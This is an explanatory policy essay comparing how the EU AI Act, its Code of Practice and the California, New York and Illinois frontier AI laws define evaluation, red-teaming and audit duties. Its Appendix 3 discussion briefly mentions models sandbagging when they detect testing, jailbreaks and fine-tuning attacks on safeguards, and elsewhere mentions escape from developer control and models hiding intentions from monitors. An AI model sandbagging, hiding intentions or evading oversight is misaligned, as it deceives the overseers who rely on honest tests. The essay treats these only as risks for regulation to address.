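# Which evaluations, audits and red-teaming exercises should frontier AI laws cover?

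## What an assessment duty consists of, and how a definition can fail

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The European Union's AI Act includes such duties, as do California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois became the third American state with such a law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each law centres on some requirement that developers examine their models for danger and disclose what they find.

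A developer measures a model constantly while building it, hires outsiders to attack it before release, and may pay a firm to check whether the developer followed its own safety rules. A law that requires assessment has to specify which of this work it covers, and the everyday names for the work don't identify it reliably.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines it as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. For example, giving a model 500 virology exam questions and counting the right answers is an evaluation.

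Red-teaming, known in EU law as adversarial testing, is testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. For example, a chemist might pose as a student and try to get a chatbot to provide a nerve-agent recipe, which it should refuse to do.

In an audit, someone checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Suppose a company has promised in writing to run the virology exam before every release. If an outside firm reads the test logs, interviews staff and reports whether the company kept its promise, that is an audit. Brundage and colleagues treat audits as one type of assessment, their term for any work that involves evaluation, verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) or both.

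The same work can be an evaluation, red-teaming and part of an audit. If the chemist records how many of 200 attempts succeeded, the week of red-teaming is also an evaluation, because it has measured how well the model's safeguards hold. If the developer has claimed that its safeguards stop nearly all such attempts, and an outside firm hired the chemist to check, the 200 attempts are also evidence in an audit. Brundage and colleagues cite tests that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on models before release, which found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those tests were evaluations. Whether one of them was also red-teaming depends on how the testers worked, and it would be an audit only if they compared the results with some standard and reported a conclusion.

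### The parts of a duty

An assessment duty is a legal obligation to carry out, commission, disclose or submit to an evaluation, audit or red-teaming exercise. To work, it has to specify whom it binds, what the assessment must cover, which activities count as an assessment, what triggers the duty, who does the work, to what standard, and who sees the results. A gap in any one of these can make the others ineffective.

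The assessment duty that California's SB 53 imposes at release applies to only some of the developers the law covers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers must list a website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, none of which requires a test. Only a "large frontier developer" must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

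An assessment duty can require someone to examine the model, the system or the company. The model is the trained program, and the system is the model plus the filters, instructions and tools around it in a product. The company matters because it can offer a safe product while poorly guarding a dangerous model on its servers. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole organisation, and warn of what they call abstraction errors, in which people treat a sound test of one component as a finding about the whole. They add that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Under SB 53, the summaries published at release concern the model, while a separate duty covers the company's practices. That duty requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which states how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including its cybersecurity, its internal governance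 and its own use of its models.

The statutes are least specific about which activities count as an assessment, but they do define the risk that an assessment must address. In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, compares SB 53 with the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. The Code also lists harmful manipulation, so its list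 would cover a test of whether a model can mislead voters on a large scale, while the states' list would not.

The definitions in California's SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws cover much the same terms, but none of the three laws defines "assessment", "evaluation", "red-teaming" or "audit". It is therefore unclear from the definitions whether a ten-minute quiz and a two-month study both count as assessments.

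Deployment triggers California's release duty. For internal use, the same law requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028.

A law can assign the assessment to the developer, an outside party or the government. California leaves it to the developer, which must describe its approach to using third parties and report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that involved none could meet that reporting requirement by saying so. The Code of Practice is stricter. According to Kodama and Chen, its signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators for a new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

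The standard is how good the work has to be. In California, it comes mostly from the developer's own framework. New York's version differs by a few words. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The Code is more concrete and recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release.

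The last element of an assessment duty is who receives the results. An assessment that only its author reads may still improve a model, but outsiders can't judge its quality. California's release summaries go to the public, though the developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. The summaries about internal use go to the state in confidence and are exempt from public-records requests.

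### Which developers the laws reach

The laws identify frontier models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* (2026), the law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way by its own decision, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes. The article has no revenue test. A company whose model is above the threshold has the duties whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen give the example of Meta, which declined to sign and so has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

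California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. All three reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The same figures appear in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's act originally identified large developers by computing power, but the legislature then copied California's revenue figure, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

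The rules' start dates differ more than their numbers do. The EU's and California's rules are in force, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from that day, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

The two kinds of threshold also do different jobs. The European number is enough to bring a model in, but a model below it can still qualify on its capabilities. In the three states a model below the number is not a frontier model at all, however capable it is. (All three count later fine-tuning towards the total, which closes one obvious way of staying under it.)

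Lawmakers like compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and others can check it afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses its weakness, which is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, a highly capable model may need less compute, and a fixed threshold will then miss it. The paper traces how the definition in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, changed during drafting. To avoid missing capable models that used little compute, the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version, which the governor vetoed, replaced that clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so that cheaper models would not be covered.

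California now reviews its thresholds every year. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will cover it, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The review does not cover what counts as an assessment.

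### How a label can defeat a duty

If a duty depends on what an exercise is called, a developer can avoid the duty by changing the name. Suppose a statute requires companies to publish the results of all "red-teaming". A company could rename its red team the product hardening group, keep running the same attacks and finding the same flaws, and publish nothing. It could do this without lying or, on a literal reading, breaking the law.

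A developer can also do the opposite and claim the name for work that does not deserve it. If a statute requires an annual "audit" and says no more, a company could hire a consultant who spends two days confirming that the safety documents exist, opens none of the test logs, and signs a report labelled an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn of this danger when they write that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". The Institute for Law & AI's paper objects to compute thresholds by citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same objection applies to the word "audit", which is useful evidence of scrutiny only as long as nobody gains by using it loosely.

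These two failures need opposite fixes, which is the main reason the drafting is hard. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures the properties of a model. If a law used that definition in a duty to disclose every evaluation, a company would have to disclose the product hardening group's results, whatever the group calls itself, along with thousands of routine measurements that no regulator wants to read. If the law used the same definition in a duty to evaluate a model before release, a company could comply by asking the model ten quiz questions. A narrow definition would make the duty to evaluate more demanding but the duty to disclose easier to escape. A law may therefore need to define "evaluation" differently for each duty.

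Lawyers have two basic ways to write the definition. A label-based definition covers an activity because of its name or the document it was done under. A functional definition covers an activity because of what it does, whatever it is called. American drug law uses both. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines "drug" partly by reference to an official list, the United States Pharmacopoeia, as Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) note in *Defining "Frontier AI"*. It also counts as a drug any article intended to treat or prevent disease. A face cream promoted as a cure for eczema is a drug under that second test, even if its maker sells it as a cosmetic.

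SB 53 contains a milder version of the same mixture. The release report must summarise assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework", so this duty covers an exercise only if the developer ran it under that framework. The quarterly summary about internal use must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, with no mention of the framework. An exploratory red-teaming exercise that a company ran outside its framework could therefore fall outside the first duty, while a comparable exercise on internal use would fall under the second. The release report doesn't need a particular title, and a developer that puts the required information in a "system card" or "model card" has complied.

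A major drawback of functional wording is that it leaves companies unsure what they must do. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, when a rule's scope is unclear, some firms will do more than the law requires out of caution, while others will unintentionally do too little and be punished. Naming a specific test or document removes that uncertainty, but a list of names ages quickly because testing methods change within months, and revising it can be slow. Van Arsdale and Frazier report that US federal agencies estimate that issuing a rule takes between six months and more than four years, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. Federal regulations that adopt an outside technical standard must also name a particular version, so a better version does not apply until the agency updates the regulation.

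### Four ways to draw the line

Current laws and proposals take four approaches to deciding which activities count. The first defines the duty by what an activity does, which is broadly the approach of Article 55 of the AI Act. The second ties the duty to named documents, above all the framework that the developer writes for itself. American states have mostly chosen this approach, and Illinois adds an audit to check whether developers comply. The third specifies who may do the assessing and trusts those bodies to decide what a proper assessment involves. Under proposals of this kind, government would license or approve private assessors, often called independent verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit auditors and a body to oversee them. In the fourth approach, government itself evaluates the model or inspects the company. The European Commission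 has had this power since August 2, 2026, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

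## First view: define the duty by what the activity does

The first argument for a functional definition is that testing methods change quickly, while an agency can need years to change a rule. The EU's Code of Practice lists question sets, benchmarks and simulations as examples of model evaluation. It also lists "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault. A statute that required "benchmark testing" would miss most of these methods, but one that required developers to find out whether their models could cause a catastrophe would cover them all, along with methods not yet invented.

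A duty defined by an activity's purpose is also harder to evade than one defined by its procedure. If the duty covers any work that reveals how a model could cause serious harm, a company can't avoid it by renaming its red team a product hardening group. It would have to stop the attacks, but it needs their results to fix its product.

The European Union's rules are the fullest example of this approach. They consist of one binding sentence in Article 55 of the AI Act, a recital that explains it, and the Code, which is voluntary and far more detailed.

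### Article 55 and recital 114

Article 55(1)(a) applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, usually the company that developed it. The provider must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" for the stated purpose of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

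A protocol is a written procedure that lets different teams run a test the same way. "Standardised" suggests a procedure that many developers share, but the Act doesn't name one. Instead, Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available.

"State of the art" tends to conflict with standardisation, because the newest methods are usually the least standardised. If a university group finds a better way to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, years may pass before a standards body adopts it. Until then, a developer that keeps to the shared protocol could fall behind the state of the art, while one that adopts the new method may have no shared protocol to follow. The most workable reading is probably that a developer must follow a written, repeatable procedure and keep it current. The Code's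 glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. It places this above "best practice", which is what the developers of these models accept as best, so companies can't lower the standard by agreeing on easy tests.

The sentence names only one method, adversarial testing. The word "including" makes it a minimum, so a developer that did only red-teaming could still fall short. The duty to document also matters because it creates a record that a regulator can request, whatever name the company filed it under.

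The final phrase leaves open whose purpose counts. Suppose a company attacks its model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and says it did so only to improve the product. If the company has to disclose all testing done "with a view to" finding systemic risks, that statement might let it withhold the results. But if it has to perform such testing, the statement would tend to count against it, because it would need to point to other work that met the requirement. A definition by purpose is therefore safer in a duty to test than in a duty to disclose. For disclosure, the Code uses relevance instead. A developer's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must include all results of evaluations "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", whatever the company's reason for running them.

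The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds some detail, although recitals help courts to interpret an EU law and don't create duties of their own. It refers to "the necessary model evaluations, in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so the main time for testing is before release, but testing at other times counts too. Developers may do this work "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which allows in-house testing and doesn't specify when a developer needs outside testers. The recital also calls for developers to assess risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle.

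The Act's long list of definitions includes "systemic risk" but not "model evaluation", "adversarial testing" or "state of the art". Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests a developer must run, how long they should last, how skilled the testers must be or what result is good enough. The European Commission's summary of the duties says developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "including via performing model evaluations". On that reading, evaluation is a way to learn about risk, and a test that reveals nothing about risk doesn't help a developer comply.

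### How the Code defines an evaluation

Most of the missing detail is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its glossary defines "model evaluation" as "a systemic risk assessment technique" that developers can use at every stage of the assessment. Systemic risk assessment means identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. The definition lists no methods and sets no minimum size, and an activity qualifies because of its role in finding out how dangerous a model is.

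On its own, that definition would let a ten-question quiz count. Measure 3.2 of the chapter narrows it by requiring evaluations to examine the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) and its effects. The methods must be at least state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. Developers must also include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted without following a fixed list of questions, so a fixed quiz of any length would not be enough.

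The definition of "independent external" works similarly. An evaluator qualifies, whatever it calls itself, if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This test is hard to apply when the developer pays the firm that tests its model, as often happens, because the glossary doesn't specify how much income from one client makes an evaluator dependent. The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators that addresses this.

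In Recital 9 of the chapter, signatories (the companies that have signed the Code) accept that all its commitments "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". Lawyers call this purposive interpretation, which means choosing the meaning that best serves a rule's aim when the wording is unclear. It is the Code's main defence against relabelling. The company with the product hardening group might argue that its attacks were quality control and so not a "risk assessment technique". A purposive reader would reply that the attacks showed how the safeguards fail, and that leaving them out of the report would defeat its purpose.

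Purposive reading can also help a developer. Recital 6 allows a company to use other means if it can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes, so a developer could argue that a cheaper method serves the objective just as well. Sometimes the developer will be right, but the argument still has to be about whether the method works, which is better than arguing about what to call it.

### Full evaluations and lighter ones

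A definition this broad covers a great deal of ordinary work, so Measure 1.2 divides evaluations into two grades with different standards.

The lower grade consists of "lighter-touch" evaluations, which developers run throughout a model's life. They can be automated and don't have to meet the quality standards in the chapter's Appendix 3. The developer chooses what triggers them, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. It must describe and justify these trigger points in its safety framework. For example, a company might run an automated chemistry test each time training compute doubles.

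The higher grade is the full risk assessment, which a developer must complete at least before it places a model on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must repeat the process when something undermines its earlier conclusion, such as a serious incident or a material change in the model's capabilities, but it can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

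Results from the lower grade can lead to work in the higher one. If the automated chemistry test shows an unexpected jump, the developer must either widen the assessment or run the full process. The definition of "evaluation" can stay broad because the quality standard applies only where a release decision depends on the result.

### What Appendix 3 requires

The first requirement is rigour, which has three parts. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as run. For the virology exam in the earlier example, the developer would need enough questions to rule out luck and would have to check that the answers were not in the training data. External validity means that we can use the result to draw conclusions about the world outside the test. A high exam score doesn't show that a model can help someone in a laboratory, so the developer would have to document how the exam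 differs from real work, and might add an uplift study with human volunteers. Reproducibility means that others can repeat the test with the same data, code and conditions and get consistent results.

The next requirement is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, because the testers wrote poor prompts or because it lacked a tool that real users would have. It may also deliberately underperform after detecting that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce these errors. They must also apply at least as much skill as likely misusers would, and give the model the kind of tools it will have in use. A virology exam on a model that refuses half the questions would not meet this standard, because a determined attacker would find a way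 around the refusals.

Safeguards need their own tests. The more a developer's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including under attack. The Code mentions jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model slightly to remove its refusals. A company that relies on a filter to block weapons questions must therefore test it against attempts to get around it, as well as against direct requests.

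Under Appendix 3, testing teams must also combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk. The appendix suggests a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as evidence of this expertise. Testers need adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chains of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer) and its internal activations. They also need enough computing power, staff and engineering support to notice when a software bug has lowered a score.

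Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a developer that allows ten hasn't automatically broken a commitment, but it would need a good explanation. Giving a number of days does more to limit shallow testing than another paragraph about rigour would, because an outsider can check how long the testing took.

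The duty to bring in outside evaluators has a second exception besides the one for a "similarly safe or safer" model. It applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days (a period unrelated to testing time), and promptly notifying any evaluators it identifies. A developer that relies on this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that uses either exception must justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office.

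An early draft of the Code was simpler. As quoted by The Decoder, it committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. Each exception in the final version is easy to defend on its own. A small update to an old model may not need a month of outside work, and a rule would be pointless if no company could meet it for lack of evaluators. But the developer first judges whether each exception applies, and the "similarly safe or safer" exception matters more than the other because a company could use it repeatedly.

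### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The test in Appendix 2 compares a new model with an older one, called the safe reference model, separately for each systemic risk. The new model can therefore be similarly safe in terms of biological weapons risk but not cyberattack risk.

An older model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or if it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report. The developer must also know enough about the older model, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The first route is generous because a model released in early 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's full process.

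The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
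3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

Suppose a reference model scores 62% on a virology benchmark and 70% on a general one. A smaller, cheaper version that scores 58% and 66% easily meets the second condition. If a successor scores 63% and 79%, the extra point in virology may be noise, but the developer has to argue that the nine-point general gain is minor and doesn't make the model more useful to someone building a weapon. A third model that matches the reference on both scores but comes with a new tool that lets it order laboratory supplies would meet the second condition and probably fail the first.

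If a model passes this comparison for a risk, the developer needs no outside evaluation of that risk before release and need not give outside evaluators free access to study it afterwards. If the model passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise expects for its most capable models. The developer also need not publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model.

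The developer decides whether the test is met. Appendix 2 refers to signatories "making their assessment" and calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty, such as measurement errors. Signatories must justify their conclusion in the report to the AI Office. However, the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market, and the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office receives an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. There is no approval step, so if the AI Office disagrees with the conclusion, people will usually be using the model already.

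If each new model could become the reference for the next, small increases might also add up to a large one without any single comparison failing. The text doesn't clearly rule this out. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment. On a strict reading, a model excused from outside evaluation has not done so, but a lenient reader could say it has, because the developer completed every step that applied to it. The strict reading fits the Code's objective better, and recital 9 supports it.

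### An American definition, now revoked

The United States briefly had its own functional definition. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 defined "AI red-teaming" as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and that dedicated "red teams" most often carry it out, using adversarial methods. Because of the words "often" and "most often", these features were not requirements, so an exercise could count as AI red-teaming without a dedicated red team.

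The order used the definition in a reporting duty for companies developing the most powerful models. They had to give the federal government the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

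The American wording was broader than Article 55 because it covered a search for any flaw, however trivial, but narrower because it required the testing to be "structured". A company could have argued that an engineer's weekend spent trying to break a model was not a structured effort, even if the engineer found something alarming.

### Three objections

Critics can argue that functional definitions don't give companies fair notice. A company that breaches Article 55 risks a heavy fine, so it should be able to know in advance what the article requires. The phrase "state of the art" offers little help, because its meaning changes without any vote or publication. The Code adds detail but relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of the assessment.

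One reply is that such standards are common. EU data protection law, for example, has required companies since 2018 to take account of the state of the art when they secure personal data. The Code also gives developers a reasonably clear way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that companies may choose another way, and the uncertainty falls mainly on those that do.

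The small number of companies also makes the notice objection manageable for now. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. A regulator can explain a vague standard to a dozen large companies with legal departments, but would struggle to do so for a hundred. The objection will get stronger if the compute threshold stays where it is. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, and they asked the Commission to keep the duties to the most advanced models and to update the chapter regularly, for instance every two years.

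Vague terms create a different problem when developers decide what they mean. In November 2026, Martino Lena argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that still depend partly on developers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and she writes that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her description slightly overstates the problem for signatories of the Code, who must justify in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable and keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment in case the AI Office asks. But the AI Office has to know to ask. Her point still holds for everyone outside the Commission, since the public sees at most a summary, and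 it holds more strongly for companies that haven't signed.

A second objection is that functional definitions are too broad because they cover the routine tests that engineers run during training, almost any of which could bear on some risk. The Code largely answers this. Lighter-touch evaluations are exempt from Appendix 3, the report covers only results relevant to systemic risk, and recital 3 makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk. The Act's exclusion for research and prototyping before release also removes some work from its scope. But a functional definition can't remove the need to judge which results are relevant. A cautious company will report too much, and a company with something to hide will decide that an unfavourable result is irrelevant. The AI Office can, however, ask for the underlying records and compare them with the report.

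The third objection, that such duties discourage testing, is harder to answer. If every test can create an obligation, a developer may prefer not to test. Before federal guidance existed, for example, the American order required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted. The duty fell most heavily on the developers that tested most, and a company that did no red-teaming had no results to report.

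The European rules prevent the crudest version of this by requiring the testing itself, so a developer that avoids looking for biological risks breaches Article 55. But developers still have an incentive not to test beyond that minimum. A researcher at a company might propose an unusual experiment, beyond the current state of the art, to see whether a released model can hide its intentions from monitors. If the experiment finds something, the company may have to update its report, repeat the full assessment and possibly restrict the model. None of this happens if nobody runs the experiment, so a manager could easily decide to spend the budget on something else.

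Two features of the Code reduce a developer's incentive to avoid looking for dangers. First, for models that are not similarly safe or safer, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and in ordinary cases can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A developer that chooses not to look for a problem therefore risks having outsiders find and publish it. Second, the state of the art changes, so once other researchers have shown that the unusual experiment works, it may become part of what Article 55 requires. These features don't remove the incentive entirely, and they do little about models that a company uses only internally, because those are never released for outsiders to test. A lawmaker who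 took the objection seriously could also protect voluntary research, for example by not penalising a company for a danger that it found and promptly reported.

### What enforcement has clarified since August 2026

Until recently, developers had only the texts to guide them. In August 2026, the Commission gained enforcement powers that allow the AI Office to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

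Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. He describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The questions give some idea of how the Commission reads the duty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). None of these questions depends on what a company calls its tests. They cover whether outside testing took place, whether the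 testers could do the job properly, and whether anyone acted on the results.

Virkkunen gave more detail in October, as reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety requests had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. She said that evaluating such models now takes a high level of expertise and enough time, so the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how external evaluation should work. That answers part of the notice objection for those companies, but the guidance is less help to a developer that crosses the threshold next year and never received the letter. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some companies did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Such private dialogue can clarify a vague duty only for the companies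 involved.

In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, the AI Office called the involvement of outside evaluators a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It cited Article 55(1)(b), the general duty to assess and mitigate those risks, which suggests that it bases the evaluators' role on the statute. If outside evaluation is part of that duty, companies such as Meta that have not signed the Code are still bound by it. But Article 55(1)(b) doesn't mention outside evaluators, and recital 114 calls for internal or external testing only "as appropriate", so a company that preferred to test in-house would have a respectable argument in court. The AI Office also describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

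Requests for information don't settle whether any developer's testing was good enough. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as a preliminary tool. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Developers would learn much more from a decision on whether a particular set of tests satisfied Article 55 than they have from the requests.

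What the duty requires also keeps changing. On November 27, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The office asked what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay their findings. If embedded evaluation becomes the state of the art, Article 55 could require it for some risks without the Act being amended, and a developer planning next year's tests can't yet know whether it will.

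## Second view: tie the duty to named documents and the developer's own framework

American states have avoided most of the uncertainty of Article 55 by asking for documents. A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and report on the results when it releases a model. California, New York and Illinois all use "the same core regulatory template" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under these laws, a developer must test a model because it committed to do so in its own framework, not because the law directly orders the test.

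### The case for named documents

This approach gives developers certainty. A compliance officer can work from a list: ten topics for the framework, seven basic facts about each new model, and four summaries of how the company assessed its risks. The officer doesn't have to guess what a regulator will consider "state of the art" in eighteen months.

The approach also suits a field that hasn't settled how to test. When California's expert working group on frontier models asked for public comments on its draft report in March 2025, people complained of a lack of evaluation standards, an immature market for outside evaluation and poor access to models, according to *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the legislature had written a particular virology exam into the statute that year, developers might still be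 running it. SB 53 lets developers choose the method. The committee's second analysis, from September 2025, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

Finally, the state can enforce a published promise. The largest developers had frameworks before SB 53, but these were voluntary, and a company could drop a commitment when it became inconvenient. The commitments are now legally binding, as Kodama and Chen point out, and breaking one can cost up to $1 million. Suppose a framework promises two weeks of outside red-teaming before each release, and the company cuts this to two days because a rival is about to launch. The attorney general only has to show that the company fell short of the number it chose, not that two weeks is the right amount.

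Anthropic made a version of this argument when it supported the bill. In a letter the committee quotes, it warned that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since by its own account the law would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. That interest doesn't undermine the argument, because any company that means to keep its promises benefits when its rivals have to keep theirs.

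### What the three statutes require

The table compares how the laws treat assessment. It uses AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the final text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's treatment of each topic | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" it | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" it | Same as California |
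| Risk assessments in the release report | Summaries of those "conducted pursuant to" the framework, with results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Third-party evaluators in the release report | "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | Same | Same |
| Risk from internal use | Summary of "any assessment", quarterly or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Close to California, with a role for the state agency in agreeing updates |
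| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

On risk assessment, all three frameworks must cover "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer promises to act. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold. The committee wanted thresholds in the law partly so that outside experts could test a model against them and check what the developer reported, although the developer chooses both the threshold and the test for it.

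The framework must also cover "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", but a developer could probably comply by explaining that it relies on its own staff. The committee understood SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess risk.

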